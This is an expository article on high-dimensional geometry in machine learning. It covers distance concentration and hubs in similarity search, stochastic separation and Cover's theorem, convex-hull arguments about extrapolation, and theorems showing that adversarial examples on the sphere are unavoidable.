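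In n dimensions, the gap between the farthest and nearest L_p distances scales as n^(1/p − 1/2). It grows as √n for p = 1, stays roughly constant for p = 2, and shrinks to zero for p = 3 or more. The distances themselves grow as n^(1/p), so the contrast, which is the gap divided by the nearest distance, falls as 1/√n for every p, including p = 1.

The choice of p in the Lₚ distance changes the contrast only by a constant factor, which for uniform coordinates is proportional to 1/√(2p + 1). L₁ distance therefore has about 29% more contrast than Euclidean distance, the same gain as reducing the dimension from 1000 to 600.

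More contrast does not guarantee better neighbours, so Aggarwal and colleagues also counted how often a point's neighbours shared its label. L₁ beat Euclidean distance on all five of their classification datasets, but by very different amounts. On Musk, a set of chemical measurements, the count was 683 for L₁ and 405 for Euclidean distance, against 140 for random matches. On a breast-cancer dataset, the counts were 5196 and 5052. These datasets were small tables of hand-chosen measurements, so the results are weak evidence about vectors learned by a neural network.

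### Hubs

If each point in a collection of N points has a list of its k nearest neighbours, the lists have Nk places in total, so a point appears in k lists on average. In high dimensions the appearances can be very uneven. A few points, called hubs, appear in a great many lists, and many others, called antihubs, appear in none.

Gaussian data show why. The squared distance from a query y to a candidate x is

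‖y‖² + ‖x‖² − 2⟨x, y⟩.

The squared distance from a query q to a candidate x is ‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2q·x. The first term is the same for every candidate. If the points are independent standard Gaussians in n dimensions, the second term has standard deviation √(2n) across candidates and the third about 2√n, so about a third of the variance comes from the candidate's own length. That length doesn't depend on the query, so a candidate near the centre of the data has an advantage with every query. This hardly matters in low dimensions, where a query's nearest neighbours usually lie close to it wherever it is in the data.

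With 20,000 Gaussian points in 1000 dimensions and a list of each point's five nearest neighbours, a point of average length appears in about 0.4 lists, while a point whose squared length is three standard deviations below average appears in about 330. Roughly one point in a thousand is that short.

The uniform distribution on the sphere has no such hubs, since every point has the same average distance to the rest. Rescaling vectors from real data to length 1 does not guarantee this. If they tend to point in a common direction, the vectors closest to that direction have higher cosines, on average, with the rest.

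Hubs also occur in current image embeddings, though less severely than in Gaussian data. *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, measured them for several encoders. The mildest case was a set of ImageNet photographs encoded by DINOv2 in 1024 dimensions. The most frequent 1% of points appeared in lists of five nearest neighbours more than 4 times as often as average, and 10% of points appeared in no list. Without hubs, the most frequent 1% would appear slightly more than 2 times as often as average, and less than 1% of points would appear in no list. For Gaussian data in 1000 dimensions, the calculation above gives a ratio of roughly 30 for the most frequent 1%.

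Hubs harm retrieval because one document can appear in the results for many unrelated queries. One remedy is to subtract the mean vector. Another, called scaling, lowers the scores of candidates that are close to queries in general. According to *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025), scaling works better for searching images with text or text with images.

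### An argument about generative AI

Two papers published in 2026 draw philosophical conclusions from distance concentration. Levin (2026), in *Epistemology of Generative AI*, argues as follows:

1. Generative models represent text as vectors with hundreds or thousands of coordinates.
2. In spaces like these, random points have nearly the same length, and the farthest is hardly farther away than the nearest.
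3. So "distance itself ceases to be a useful carrier of meaning", and classifying things by how close they are no longer works.
4. Direction still carries meaning, because when most vectors are nearly perpendicular, even a small cosine stands out.
5. Meaningful data lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and nearby points on that surface have similar meanings.

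Levin concludes that generative models produce knowledge by navigating this surface, rather than by reasoning with symbols or recombining training data. Levin's second paper, *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science* (2026), repeats the geometric argument and applies it to education.

The second premise is correct for random points, as the table for the sphere shows. But the third and fourth cannot both hold. For vectors of equal length r,

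‖x − y‖² = 2r²(1 − cos θ),

so distance and cosine rank neighbours in exactly the same order. Levin uses a version of this formula to derive the loss of contrast, and then treats the cosine as if it had escaped. Suppose two unit vectors in 768 dimensions have a cosine of 0.3. Their cosine is 8.3 standard deviations above the average for random pairs, and their distance, 1.18, is about 9 standard deviations below the average. If the cosine stands out, so does the distance.

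The fifth premise also conflicts with the third, because it brings back the idea that nearby points have similar meanings. Levin acknowledges that the theorems assume Gaussian vectors with independent components and that real embeddings don't fit this assumption, but maintains that the same tendencies appear in practice. The conclusion about navigation depends mostly on the fifth premise, so it could hold without the claim that distance fails.

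### Why a real match can become easier to find

The argument that similarity search fails because random points are nearly equidistant relies on the right answer being a random point too. Lopez Fune argues similarly that high dimension destabilises retrieval for chatbots that look up documents. The experiments used 500 synthetic points with independent coordinates, from seven kinds of distribution, in 2 to 10,000 dimensions. As the dimension grew, the gap between the best and second-best cosines shrank, and small disturbances changed the results more often. But the points were drawn independently, so neither of the top two candidates had any real relation to the query. Performance on a simulated retrieval task also got worse with dimension. Whether real search gets worse depends on how the similarity between a query and its match changes with dimension.

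Suppose a query has a cosine of 0.3 with the one relevant document, and the database also holds a million unrelated documents with random directions. In 100 dimensions, about 1,200 unrelated documents rank above the relevant one. In 1000 dimensions, the highest cosine among the unrelated documents is about 0.15, so the relevant one ranks first by a wide margin. Concentration helps here because it pushes the cosines of the unrelated documents towards zero.

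This works only if the cosine of the match stays at 0.3 as the dimension grows. If the query and the document agree on only s of the n coordinates and the rest are noise, their cosine is about s/n. For the match to beat a million random documents, s must be above about 150 in 1000 dimensions and 475 in 10,000. Extra dimensions therefore help if they carry some of the similarity but hurt if they add only noise.

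Beyer and colleagues' theorem assumes that the query is independent of the data, but they note that a search is meaningful when some data point is known to match the query closely. Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger, in *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases*, objected that the case against high-dimensional search rested on overly restrictive assumptions.

### The converse, clusters and intrinsic dimension

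Robert Durrant and Ata Kabán proved a converse to the theorem in 2009. If the relative variance does not tend to 0 and the database is large enough, the farthest and nearest distances do not become indistinguishable. Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, give a version of the proof. With enough data points, the mean distance lies between the nearest and the farthest. Each distance divided by the mean then lies between nearest/farthest and farthest/nearest. If that ratio tended to 1, every normalised distance would too, and the relative variance would vanish. (The last step also requires that rare, very large distances do not dominate the variance.)

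Together, the two theorems show that the relative variance determines whether distances concentrate, and it can stay above zero when the data has clusters. In that case, distances within a cluster are smaller than distances between clusters by a fixed proportion, whatever the dimension. Beyer and colleagues add that the query must fall inside a cluster for the search to be meaningful. The search should then return the whole cluster, since its points may be almost equidistant from the query.

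Nearest-neighbour search can be useful even when the relative variance is tiny. In the earlier example of two Gaussian clusters in 1000 dimensions, with centres 20 apart, the relative variance is only about 0.003, and it would tend to 0 if n grew while the centres stayed 20 apart. But distances are about 45 within a cluster and about 49 across clusters, and each varies by only about 1, so the nearest neighbours of a query almost always come from its own cluster.

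Low intrinsic dimension also preserves contrast. If the data lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace, distances are the same as in k dimensions. Beyer and colleagues tested this by generating points in a two-dimensional plane inside spaces of up to 100 dimensions. The ratio of farthest to nearest distance behaved as it does for two-dimensional data throughout.

Real embeddings seem to fall in between. Lakshman and colleagues cite a 2024 study that put the intrinsic dimension of transformer embeddings between 20 and 60 during training, and a 2019 study that found 12 to 19 for image embeddings with 128 to 512 coordinates. For random points on the sphere, the ratio in the table is 3.4 in 20 dimensions and 1.9 in 60. These ratios leave enough contrast to rank neighbours, but far less than in three dimensions.

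Distances between raw images also keep their contrast. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, compared all pairs among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3072 values each. The difference between the largest and smallest distances was about 10 times the smallest. For images with independent, uniformly random pixel values, this ratio would be about 0.14, so the real images have about 70 times as much contrast. Part of this may come from a few nearly identical images, because a single very close pair is enough to raise the ratio. Burfitt and colleagues call the ratio relatively small, but they compare it with 55.4, the largest possible distance between two images, and a ratio cannot be meaningfully compared with a distance.

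### When vector search is stable

Vector databases search stored embeddings without comparing the query with every entry. Whether such a shortcut can find the nearest neighbour is a separate question from whether that neighbour is relevant. Beyer and colleagues observed that many search structures of the 1990s were slower than a full scan in as few as 10 dimensions.

Lakshman and colleagues tested two popular search methods on a million synthetic vectors and 1000 queries, measuring recall, the share of the true ten nearest neighbours that each method found. HNSW links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the query. IVF divides the vectors into groups, 1000 in this test, and searches only those closest to the query, in this case 250. On vectors with independent Gaussian coordinates, recall fell as the dimension grew, and it was already reduced at 32 dimensions.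 On vectors in five distinct clusters, recall held up. The settings of both methods stayed fixed, so the test shows how the kind of data affects recall at a given search effort, but not whether more effort would restore the lost recall.

Lakshman and colleagues conclude from the loss at 32 dimensions that low intrinsic dimension cannot fully explain why vector search works, since real embeddings have intrinsic dimensions in that range. They therefore measured contrast directly on embeddings of five text collections:

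- ColBERT represents a text by many vectors, one for each token. The smallest ratio of farthest to nearest distance over all queries was between 1.9 and 2.6, depending on the collection.
- SPLADE represents a text by one vector with 30,522 coordinates, most of them zero. The average ratio was between 2.4 and 4.7.

A million random points on the sphere give ratios this large only in about 60 dimensions or fewer. These measurements show that the distances have not become nearly equal. They can't prove that the embeddings are stable in the strict sense, because stability is defined by a limit as the dimension grows and each model was measured at only one dimension.

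Other work on vector databases agrees. *PDX* (2025), which proposes a faster way of storing vectors, says that embeddings from language models, which can have 1,536 dimensions, have proved more resistant to the problem than older kinds of vector. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) says that modern embeddings, with 768 dimensions for example, generally keep enough local structure for distances to be useful.

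The way a system combines vectors can also create or destroy contrast. ColBERT compares a query with a document by finding the closest document vector to each query vector and adding up those distances. Lakshman and colleagues prove that this sum keeps the contrast of the individual vectors under conditions that held on all five collections. Averaging the distances over all pairs can lose it. In their counterexample, every document contains the opposite of each of its vectors, so the average cosine distance is the same for every document.

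Many search systems combine similarity with a condition, such as "free shipping", and one way to do this is to add a fixed penalty to the distance of every item that fails the condition. Lakshman and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes any such search stable, even if the distances alone have no contrast. For unit vectors with half the items failing the condition, a penalty above 8 is enough. But the penalty only separates items that meet the condition from those that don't. It doesn't change the distances of items that meet it, so the search can be stable by the formal definition and still have no reliable way to choose the best match among them.

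## Linear separation and convex hulls of random points

Random points in high dimensions rarely have close neighbours, which makes similarity search harder but separating one point from the rest easier. A point whose direction is far from those of the others can be separated from them by a hyperplane, the set of x with ⟨w, x⟩ = c for some w and c. A linear classifier also divides its inputs with a hyperplane.

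### Cutting off every point

Take N independent points, uniformly distributed in the unit ball in n dimensions, and a number r between 0 and 1. For each point, draw the plane perpendicular to its direction at distance r from the centre. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, proved that, with probability at least

1 − N·r^n − ½N(N − 1)·(1 − r²)^(n/2),

every plane has its own point on the outer side and all the other N − 1 points on the inner side. The proof has three steps:

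1. The ball of radius r holds r^n of the volume, so each point has probability r^n of falling short of its own plane.
2. The plane cuts a cap off the ball, and this cap fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius √(1 − r²). Any other point therefore lands in the cap with probability at most ½(1 − r²)^(n/2).
3. There are N chances for the first failure and N(N − 1) for the second. Adding up their probabilities gives the bound.

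For n = 100 and r = 1/√2, both r^n and (1 − r²)^(n/2) equal 2^(−50), or about 10^(−15). With 2.7 million points, the probability of any failure is at most 0.33%. Gorban and Tyukin use a simpler formula and state a 99% probability of success. Their r is convenient but not the best, since r = 0.77 allows about 700 million points with the same 99% guarantee. In three dimensions, the bound is vacuous for three or more points, whatever r is.

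Both failure terms shrink exponentially with n, so N can grow exponentially with n. A second plane allows an even larger N, because it can separate the few points that the first plane leaves on the wrong side. In 100 dimensions, two planes separate a given point from 7 × 10^16 others with a failure probability below 5 × 10^(−9).

Gorban and Tyukin also proved a version for points in a cube with independent coordinates, but its constants are much worse. For uniform coordinates, their formula requires about 4,500 dimensions to separate one point from 20,000 others with 99% probability, whereas a normal approximation suggests about 30. They acknowledge that their estimate is far from optimal, and in their simulations with 20,000 points, separation succeeded much more often than the estimate predicts.

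### Cover's count of separable labellings

Thomas Cover's theorem of 1965 concerns every way of dividing the points into two classes, and it makes no assumption about their distribution. Take N points in n dimensions, with no n of them on a common plane through the origin. Of the 2^N ways to label them with two classes, the number that some plane through the origin can separate is exactly

2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, n−1)],

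where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If the plane can be anywhere, n + 1 replaces n.

At N = 2n this is exactly half of all labellings, in every dimension. As n grows, the proportion falls more sharply around N/n = 2. For n = 1000, planes through the origin can separate 99% of the labellings of 1900 points, 50% of those of 2000 points and 1.5% of those of 2100 points.

The two theorems are compatible because they concern different labellings. For 2.7 million points in 100 dimensions, hyperplanes can separate only about 10^485 of the roughly 10^812,781 labellings, so a randomly chosen labelling is almost certainly not separable. But with high probability, the 2.7 million labellings that single out one point are all separable.

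*Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (Levin, 2026) uses Cover's theorem to argue that a single artificial neuron becomes a different kind of device in high dimensions. Levin writes that a plane in 1000 dimensions can separate virtually any labelling of up to 2000 points, but at 2000 points it can separate only about half of the labellings. Levin also says that exclusive-or, which gives opposite corners of a square the same label, is trivial in two thousand dimensions. This is true only if the extra coordinates are not all linear functions of the original two. Padding the four corners with zeros keeps them in the same two-dimensional square, so no plane can separate the labels, while adding the single coordinate x₁x₂ makes them separable in three dimensions.

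### Correcting one error without retraining

Gorban and Tyukin proposed using separation to correct a trained system's errors without changing the system itself. For each decision, a monitor records a vector of the system's inputs, outputs and internal signals. When someone identifies an error, a small added unit, the corrector, separates the error's vector from those of the correct decisions. It then changes the system's answer whenever a new vector falls on the error's side.

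The method in *Blessing of dimensionality* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2018) finds a separating plane without iterative training. It subtracts the mean, discards directions with almost no variance and rescales the rest to have equal variance, a step called whitening. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard formula, then gives the plane from the means and covariances of the two groups.

One plane can remove several errors, but it tends to remove more correct decisions with them. If m errors have length about 1 and are nearly perpendicular, each has an inner product of only about 1/√m with their average direction, so the plane must move closer to the centre. For ten such errors in 100 dimensions, the cap it cuts off could contain up to 0.26% of the correct decisions. Similar errors are easier to remove together, so the recipe clusters errors first.

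Gorban and Tyukin's review reports a test on a neural network that detects pedestrians, using vectors with 2000 coordinates. The sample had 2896 correct detections and 189 false alarms. A single plane removed several false alarms without harming performance, but using it to remove more of them also removed more correct detections.

This is weak evidence that concentration is responsible, because the number of points, 3085, is well below twice the dimension. By Cover's theorem, unless that many points in 2000 dimensions are specially aligned, a hyperplane can separate them under almost any labelling, however they are distributed. A harder test would use many more correct decisions than dimensions.

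The method makes three demands on the representation:

- **Many directions of variation.** The review warns that counting coordinates is naive and that the intrinsic dimension matters. If the vectors behaved like uniform points in a 20-dimensional ball, a plane at r = 1/√2 could wrongly catch up to about 490 of every million correct decisions. In 100 dimensions the same bound is below one in 10^15.
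- **Enough data.** Whitening requires a reliable estimate of the variance in every direction that the corrector uses.
- **Errors that look different from correct decisions.** The theorem treats the error as one more independent random point. If the system gives nearly the same vector to an input it gets right and one it gets wrong, a plane between them will be fragile.

Even a perfect separation may correct very little. In 100 dimensions with r = 1/√2, a new vector of length near 1 triggers the corrector only if its cosine with the recorded error is above about 0.7. A similar mistake whose vector falls below that threshold goes uncorrected. Gorban and Tyukin describe how far a correction generalises as a question of great practical importance.

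### Two classes of embeddings

Real embeddings are not spread uniformly in a ball, and the vectors of one category often lie near a low-dimensional curved surface, called a manifold. According to Liqing Zhang's *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (August 2026), Grechuk and colleagues extended the separation of single points to log-concave distributions, mixtures and clustered data in 2021. Zhang's paper is about separating two whole categories.

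The paper models each category as an n-dimensional random vector with independent coordinates, whose total variance stays bounded as n grows. The vector's projection onto a random direction has, on average, a variance equal to the total variance divided by n, so each category's projections concentrate in a narrow band around their mean. Zhang concludes that if the two categories' means differ, and the direction is not perpendicular to their difference, the categories become linearly separable with high probability once n is large enough.

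The conclusion does not follow, because the projected means also move closer together. For a random direction, the distance between the projected means and the width of the bands both shrink as 1/√n, so a larger n does not help. Zhang notes that random directions are nearly perpendicular to the difference between the means, and recommends directions close to that difference. But the variance along such a direction need not be small. Suppose two bell-shaped categories have centres 1 apart along the first coordinate, with standard deviation 1 along it and no variation in any other. They meet every assumption, yet the best classifier is right only 69% of the time, however large n is.

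The model also leaves out curvature. On a curved surface the coordinates usually depend on each other, as they do on a circle, so assuming independence excludes the case that motivates the paper. The paper has no experiments or explicit rates.

### When a new point falls inside the hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them, like the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins in a board. A point lies outside the hull of the others exactly when a hyperplane separates it from them. The separation theorem therefore implies that, with high probability, no point in the sample lies in the hull of the rest.

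In 1988, Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi showed that for N uniform random points in an n-dimensional ball, a hyperplane can probably separate each point from the rest until N reaches about 2^(n/2), up to smaller factors. A rough calculation explains this threshold. The innermost point is about N^(−1/n) from the center, which is 1/√2 when N = 2^(n/2). The hyperplane through that point, perpendicular to its radius, cuts off a cap with about 2^(−n/2) of the ball's volume, enough to hold about one of the N points. With more points than this, the innermost ones lie inside the convex hull of the others.

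Below this threshold, a new random point also lies outside the hull of the earlier ones, but the number needed to put a typical new point inside is far larger. A typical point is close to the surface of the ball, where the cap beyond its plane is much smaller. The squared length of a random point is below 1 − 2x/n with probability about e^(−x), and the cap at that height holds roughly (2x/n)^(n/2) of the volume. So N must be about

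(n/2x)^(n/2)

for the hull to cover a fraction e^(−x) of the ball. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, proved this as a limit for large n. In 100 dimensions, covering half the ball takes more than 10^90 points, whereas 2^(n/2) is only about 10^15.

Other distributions need fewer points. Bonnet and colleagues cite a 1992 result by Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid that the hull of random corners of a cube fills nearly all of the cube once N is well above 1.21^n. This threshold is about 240 million for n = 100. It still grows exponentially with n, reaching about 10^66 for the 784 values of a small greyscale image.

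### The claim that learning is always extrapolation

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun, 2021) argues that above about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never lie in the convex hull of the training set. By a common definition, a model interpolates when a new input lies in that hull and extrapolates otherwise, so the paper concludes that every successful model in those dimensions is extrapolating. This challenges the frequent criticism that neural networks only interpolate between examples they have seen and fail beyond them.

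Their theoretical argument applies the Bárány–Füredi threshold, which they quote as 2^(n/2)/n, to the wrong event, that of one new point falling inside the hull. For a ball, that event requires vastly more data, so the correction strengthens their conclusion.

They tested which dimension determines whether new points fall inside the convex hull of a sample. For points on a one-dimensional curve that winds through n-dimensional space, the number of samples needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with n. For Gaussian data in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding coordinates to the surrounding space did not change the number needed. Hull membership therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, which can be much larger than the data's intrinsic dimension.

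They then tested images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet (photographs). They represented each image by up to 147 values, taken from either a central patch or a blurred, shrunken copy, and found that the share of test images inside the convex hull of the training images fell exponentially as the number of values grew. They also tested 512-dimensional embeddings from ResNet-18, an image network already trained on ImageNet, keeping 10, 20 or 30 randomly chosen coordinates. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull.

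| Images | Training images | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Keeping fewer coordinates can move a point into the hull but never out of it, so the shares of points inside the hull are no higher with all 512 coordinates than with 30.

Earlier papers had made similar observations. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses the same definition and notes that data of high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation, citing a 2009 textbook. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) proposes the hull as a test for extrapolation but notes that the test is useless when there are more dimensions than samples.

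### Whether the hull captures extrapolation

The geometric claim is sound, but we can learn little from it about how hard a prediction is. People usually call a prediction an extrapolation when it goes beyond the range of the evidence, such as forecasting next century's temperatures from this century's. Under the hull definition, both a new photograph from the same source as the training set and an X-ray shown to a model trained only on photographs count as extrapolation, so the definition doesn't distinguish the easy case from the hard one.

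A new point can lie outside the convex hull of the training data and still be very close to a training point. No point on a circle lies in the convex hull of other points on that circle, however many there are. With a million random training points on the unit circle, the nearest one to a new point is typically about three millionths away. On the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, a new point is also outside the hull of a million others, but the nearest is about 1.05 away. Predicting a smooth function at the new point is easy on the circle but may be very hard on the sphere.

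Balestriero and colleagues partly agree, concluding that the hull is a poor guide to performance and calling for better geometric definitions of interpolation and extrapolation. Read this way, their result is an argument against the hull-based definition, not evidence that networks can handle unfamiliar inputs.

*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) refines the definition by calling a prediction outside the hull extrapolation only if the new point lies in the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, and hyperpolation otherwise. This separates out the case where there are too few samples to span the space, but a new point on the circle still counts as extrapolation.

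The main reply is that the hull should be measured in the coordinates that describe how the data vary. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) trained small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and examined their last hidden layer of 128 neurons. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, reduced these values to between 2 and 16 dimensions. Four to eight dimensions were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and better classifiers needed fewer. In the compressed coordinates, the vast majority of test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images.

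This answer also depends on the choice of coordinates. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can create interpolation. They compressed all the corners of a cube to two dimensions with eight popular methods, and many corners looked surrounded in the resulting pictures, although each corner lies outside the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is better justified because it keeps what the classifier uses. But a layer that sorts images into ten classes could be low-dimensional mainly because there are only ten classes, so the result may not carry over to models with richer outputs.

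Bonnasse-Gahot also found that distance to the nearest training image predicted correct classification better than hull membership did. The comparison was possible with 16 compressed coordinates because about half the test images were inside the hull. The effect of hull membership was inconsistent across datasets and networks. Images far from every training example were more likely to be misclassified even inside the hull, while images just outside it but close to an example were usually classified correctly. The pattern also held in the original 128 coordinates. The simplest networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly, did not follow it for some measures of distance.

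This supports a view long held by François Chollet, a critic of deep learning's ability to generalise. The chapter summary of his *Deep Learning with Python* on the publisher Manning's website attributes generalisation to interpolation on the data's underlying manifold, and says that models can only handle inputs very close to their training data. The evidence on distance to the training set supports the claim about closeness for small classifiers from 2022, but does not settle how close inputs must be for larger models.

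*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) suggests that both sides of the dispute over whether networks interpolate or extrapolate are probably right, because networks interpolate along the data manifold while extrapolating outside the convex hull of the training data. Freeborn treats the dispute as a proxy for whether networks understand anything, a question that neither definition of interpolation can answer.

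How far points lie outside the training hull also matters in practice. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space, but that the extent of this extrapolation is limited. In optimisation, engineers sometimes replace an unknown constraint with a learned model and restrict the search to the training hull, where they trust the model. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) notes that, given Balestriero and colleagues' result, this restriction may be too conservative in high dimensions, and describes enlarging the hull by a margin instead.

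## Theorems that make adversarial examples unavoidable

On a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point is close to any set that holds even a millionth of the area. If a classifier gets the inputs in that set wrong, almost every input is a short step from a mistake. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues, and separately Biggio and colleagues, showed that small and often invisible changes to an image could change the label a real classifier gave it. Since 2018 several groups have used isoperimetric inequalities to prove that such changes must exist, though they make different assumptions and don't all define "adversarial example" the same way.

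### Three meanings of "adversarial example"

Let h(x) be the label that a classifier gives to an input x, let c(x) be the true label, and let x′ be a slightly changed copy of x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare h(x′) with:

- Under the prediction-change definition, x′ is adversarial if h(x′) ≠ h(x). The true label plays no part.
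- Under the corrupted-instance definition, x′ is adversarial if h(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier should recover the label of the original input.
- Under the error-region definition, x′ is adversarial if h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier must be wrong about the changed input itself.

The three definitions agree if the classifier is right about x and the change is too small to alter the true label. Both conditions usually hold when someone adds faint noise to a clear photograph, so applied papers can often leave the definition implicit. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that many do.

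A theorem about every classifier can't rely on those conditions. Suppose the true label of a point on the sphere in 1000 dimensions is "north" or "south", depending on its side of the equator, and a classifier labels every point correctly. Almost every point is close to the equator, so almost every point has an adversarial example under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. No point has one under the error-region definition, because the classifier makes no errors. A classifier that labels every point "north" has no adversarial examples under the prediction-change definition, although it is wrong about half the sphere.

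Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because only it guarantees that the classifier makes a mistake. They compared all three definitions on two classic algorithms that learn rules of the form "all of these features are present", and the measured robustness sometimes depended heavily on the definition. Vague definitions of the attacker and the classifier have also led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical work, according to *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2021).

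### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues studied a problem simple enough to analyze exactly. Each input is a random point in 500 dimensions, equally likely to come from a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere it came from. Any cutoff on the point's length between 1 and 1.3 separates the classes perfectly.

A neural network with two hidden layers of 1000 units, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

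A directed search did find errors. Starting from a correctly classified point, it repeatedly took a small step in the direction that most increased the network's loss, then rescaled the result to its original length. This kept the point on its sphere with its true label unchanged, so all three definitions agree here. On the inner sphere, the mean distance to the nearest error the search found was 0.18, while two random points on that sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

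When they trained the same kind of network in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search eventually found no errors. This doesn't prove that none existed.

### How far away the nearest error can be

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on this distance for any classifier on the sphere. Let E be the error set on the inner sphere, μ(E) its measure, and d(E) the mean distance from a random point to E.

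1. The mean of a non-negative quantity is the integral of the probability that it exceeds ε, over all ε > 0. So d(E) is the integral of 1 − μ(E_ε), where E_ε is the ε-expansion of E.
2. By Lévy's inequality, μ(E_ε) is at least μ(C_ε) for a spherical cap C with the same measure as E. So d(E) is at most d(C).
3. As for any small cap, the edge of C is at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n.
4. A random point has height 0 on average. Near the equator the surface is almost vertical, so the distance along it to the cap is almost the same as the difference in height.

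The limit is therefore

d(E) ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n, approximately,

with equality when E is a cap. (Points inside the cap have distance zero instead of a negative distance. For an error rate of 1%, this raises the mean by less than 0.2%.)

The proof sketch in the paper multiplies the difference in height by √2. That factor would be right at a height of 0.71, where the surface slopes at 45 degrees, but not near the equator. The error doesn't affect the theorem, which leaves the constant unspecified. The curve that Gilmer and colleagues plot omits the factor and matches the distances they measured to actual caps.

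For n = 500, √n is 22.4, and the limit is as follows.

| Error rate μ(E) | Largest possible mean distance d(E) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 |
| One in a million | 0.21 |
| One in ten million | 0.23 |

Reducing the error rate increases the distance to the errors very slowly. Doubling that distance from its value at a 1% error rate requires an error rate of about one in 600,000.

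### How closely trained networks followed the limit

To test how close real training comes to the limit, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks on the spheres. They trained three designs, from a small network to one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, on five amounts of data, from 1000 points to an unlimited supply, with four random starting points for each combination. Several times during training, they estimated the error rate from a million samples and the distance from 100 searches.

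The measured distances were close to the theoretical limit for every network design. A few networks appeared to exceed the limit slightly, which can happen because the search doesn't always find the nearest error. The networks' error sets were therefore about as far from typical points as error sets of that size can be.

This comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, whose errors were too rare to count. The network that made no errors in 20 million samples seems to have fallen somewhat short of the limit. It made no errors on 10 million points from the inner sphere, so its error rate there is below 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. An error set of that size could lie an average of 0.22 from points on the sphere, but the measured distance was 0.18. A single cap at that distance would cover about 3 in 100,000 of the sphere, and roughly 280 of the test points would have landed in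 it. So the errors must be spread over different parts of the sphere.

### How a network can be almost always right for the wrong reasons

One of the three designs is simple enough to show where the errors come from. This "quadratic network" squares its hidden values and adds them up. After a rotation of the coordinates, it assigns a point x to the inner sphere when

α₁x₁² + … + αₙxₙ² < 1,

where the numbers αᵢ depend on the trained weights. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The network is perfect if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. If any αᵢ is above 1, the ellipsoid cuts into the inner sphere along that axis, and if any is below 0.59, it extends beyond the outer sphere.

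With unlimited training data, the network reached a perfect solution. With a million training points it did not. According to the main text of the paper, 325 of the 500 αᵢ were outside the allowed range, and the estimated error rate was about 10^(−20). (A figure caption in the same paper gives different numbers for such a network.)

This badly warped ellipsoid can be so accurate because, for a random point, the sum averages the αᵢ over all the axes. On the inner sphere each xᵢ² is 1/n on average, so the sum is close to the mean of the αᵢ. Suppose the αᵢ follow a bell curve with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.3. About half of them are then outside the allowed range. But for n = 500 the sum has a standard deviation of only 0.019 across random points, so the threshold of 1 is more than ten standard deviations above the mean. A point is misclassified only if more of its length than usual lies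 along many of the axes with a large αᵢ at once. A directed search finds such points, although random sampling almost never does.

Training can even create these errors. Gilmer and colleagues initialized a quadratic network at a perfect solution and then trained it. Its average loss kept falling, but after 1000 steps the search could find errors again. The training objective rewards confidence on typical points, and this network could become more confident there by getting rare points wrong.

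On the spheres, then, errors can be much further from typical points only if they are rarer. The theorem does not rule out a classifier without errors, such as the quadratic network with unlimited data.

### Any concentrated distribution with a nonzero error rate

The argument needs little from the sphere itself. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, replaced the sphere with any distribution that concentrates. Let α(b) be the largest probability that can remain outside the b-expansion of a set of probability at least one half. Their theorem has two parts:

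1. If the error rate is above α(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error.
2. If α(b₂) is at most γ, then at least 1 − γ of all inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

The proof expands the error set twice, as for small sets on the sphere.

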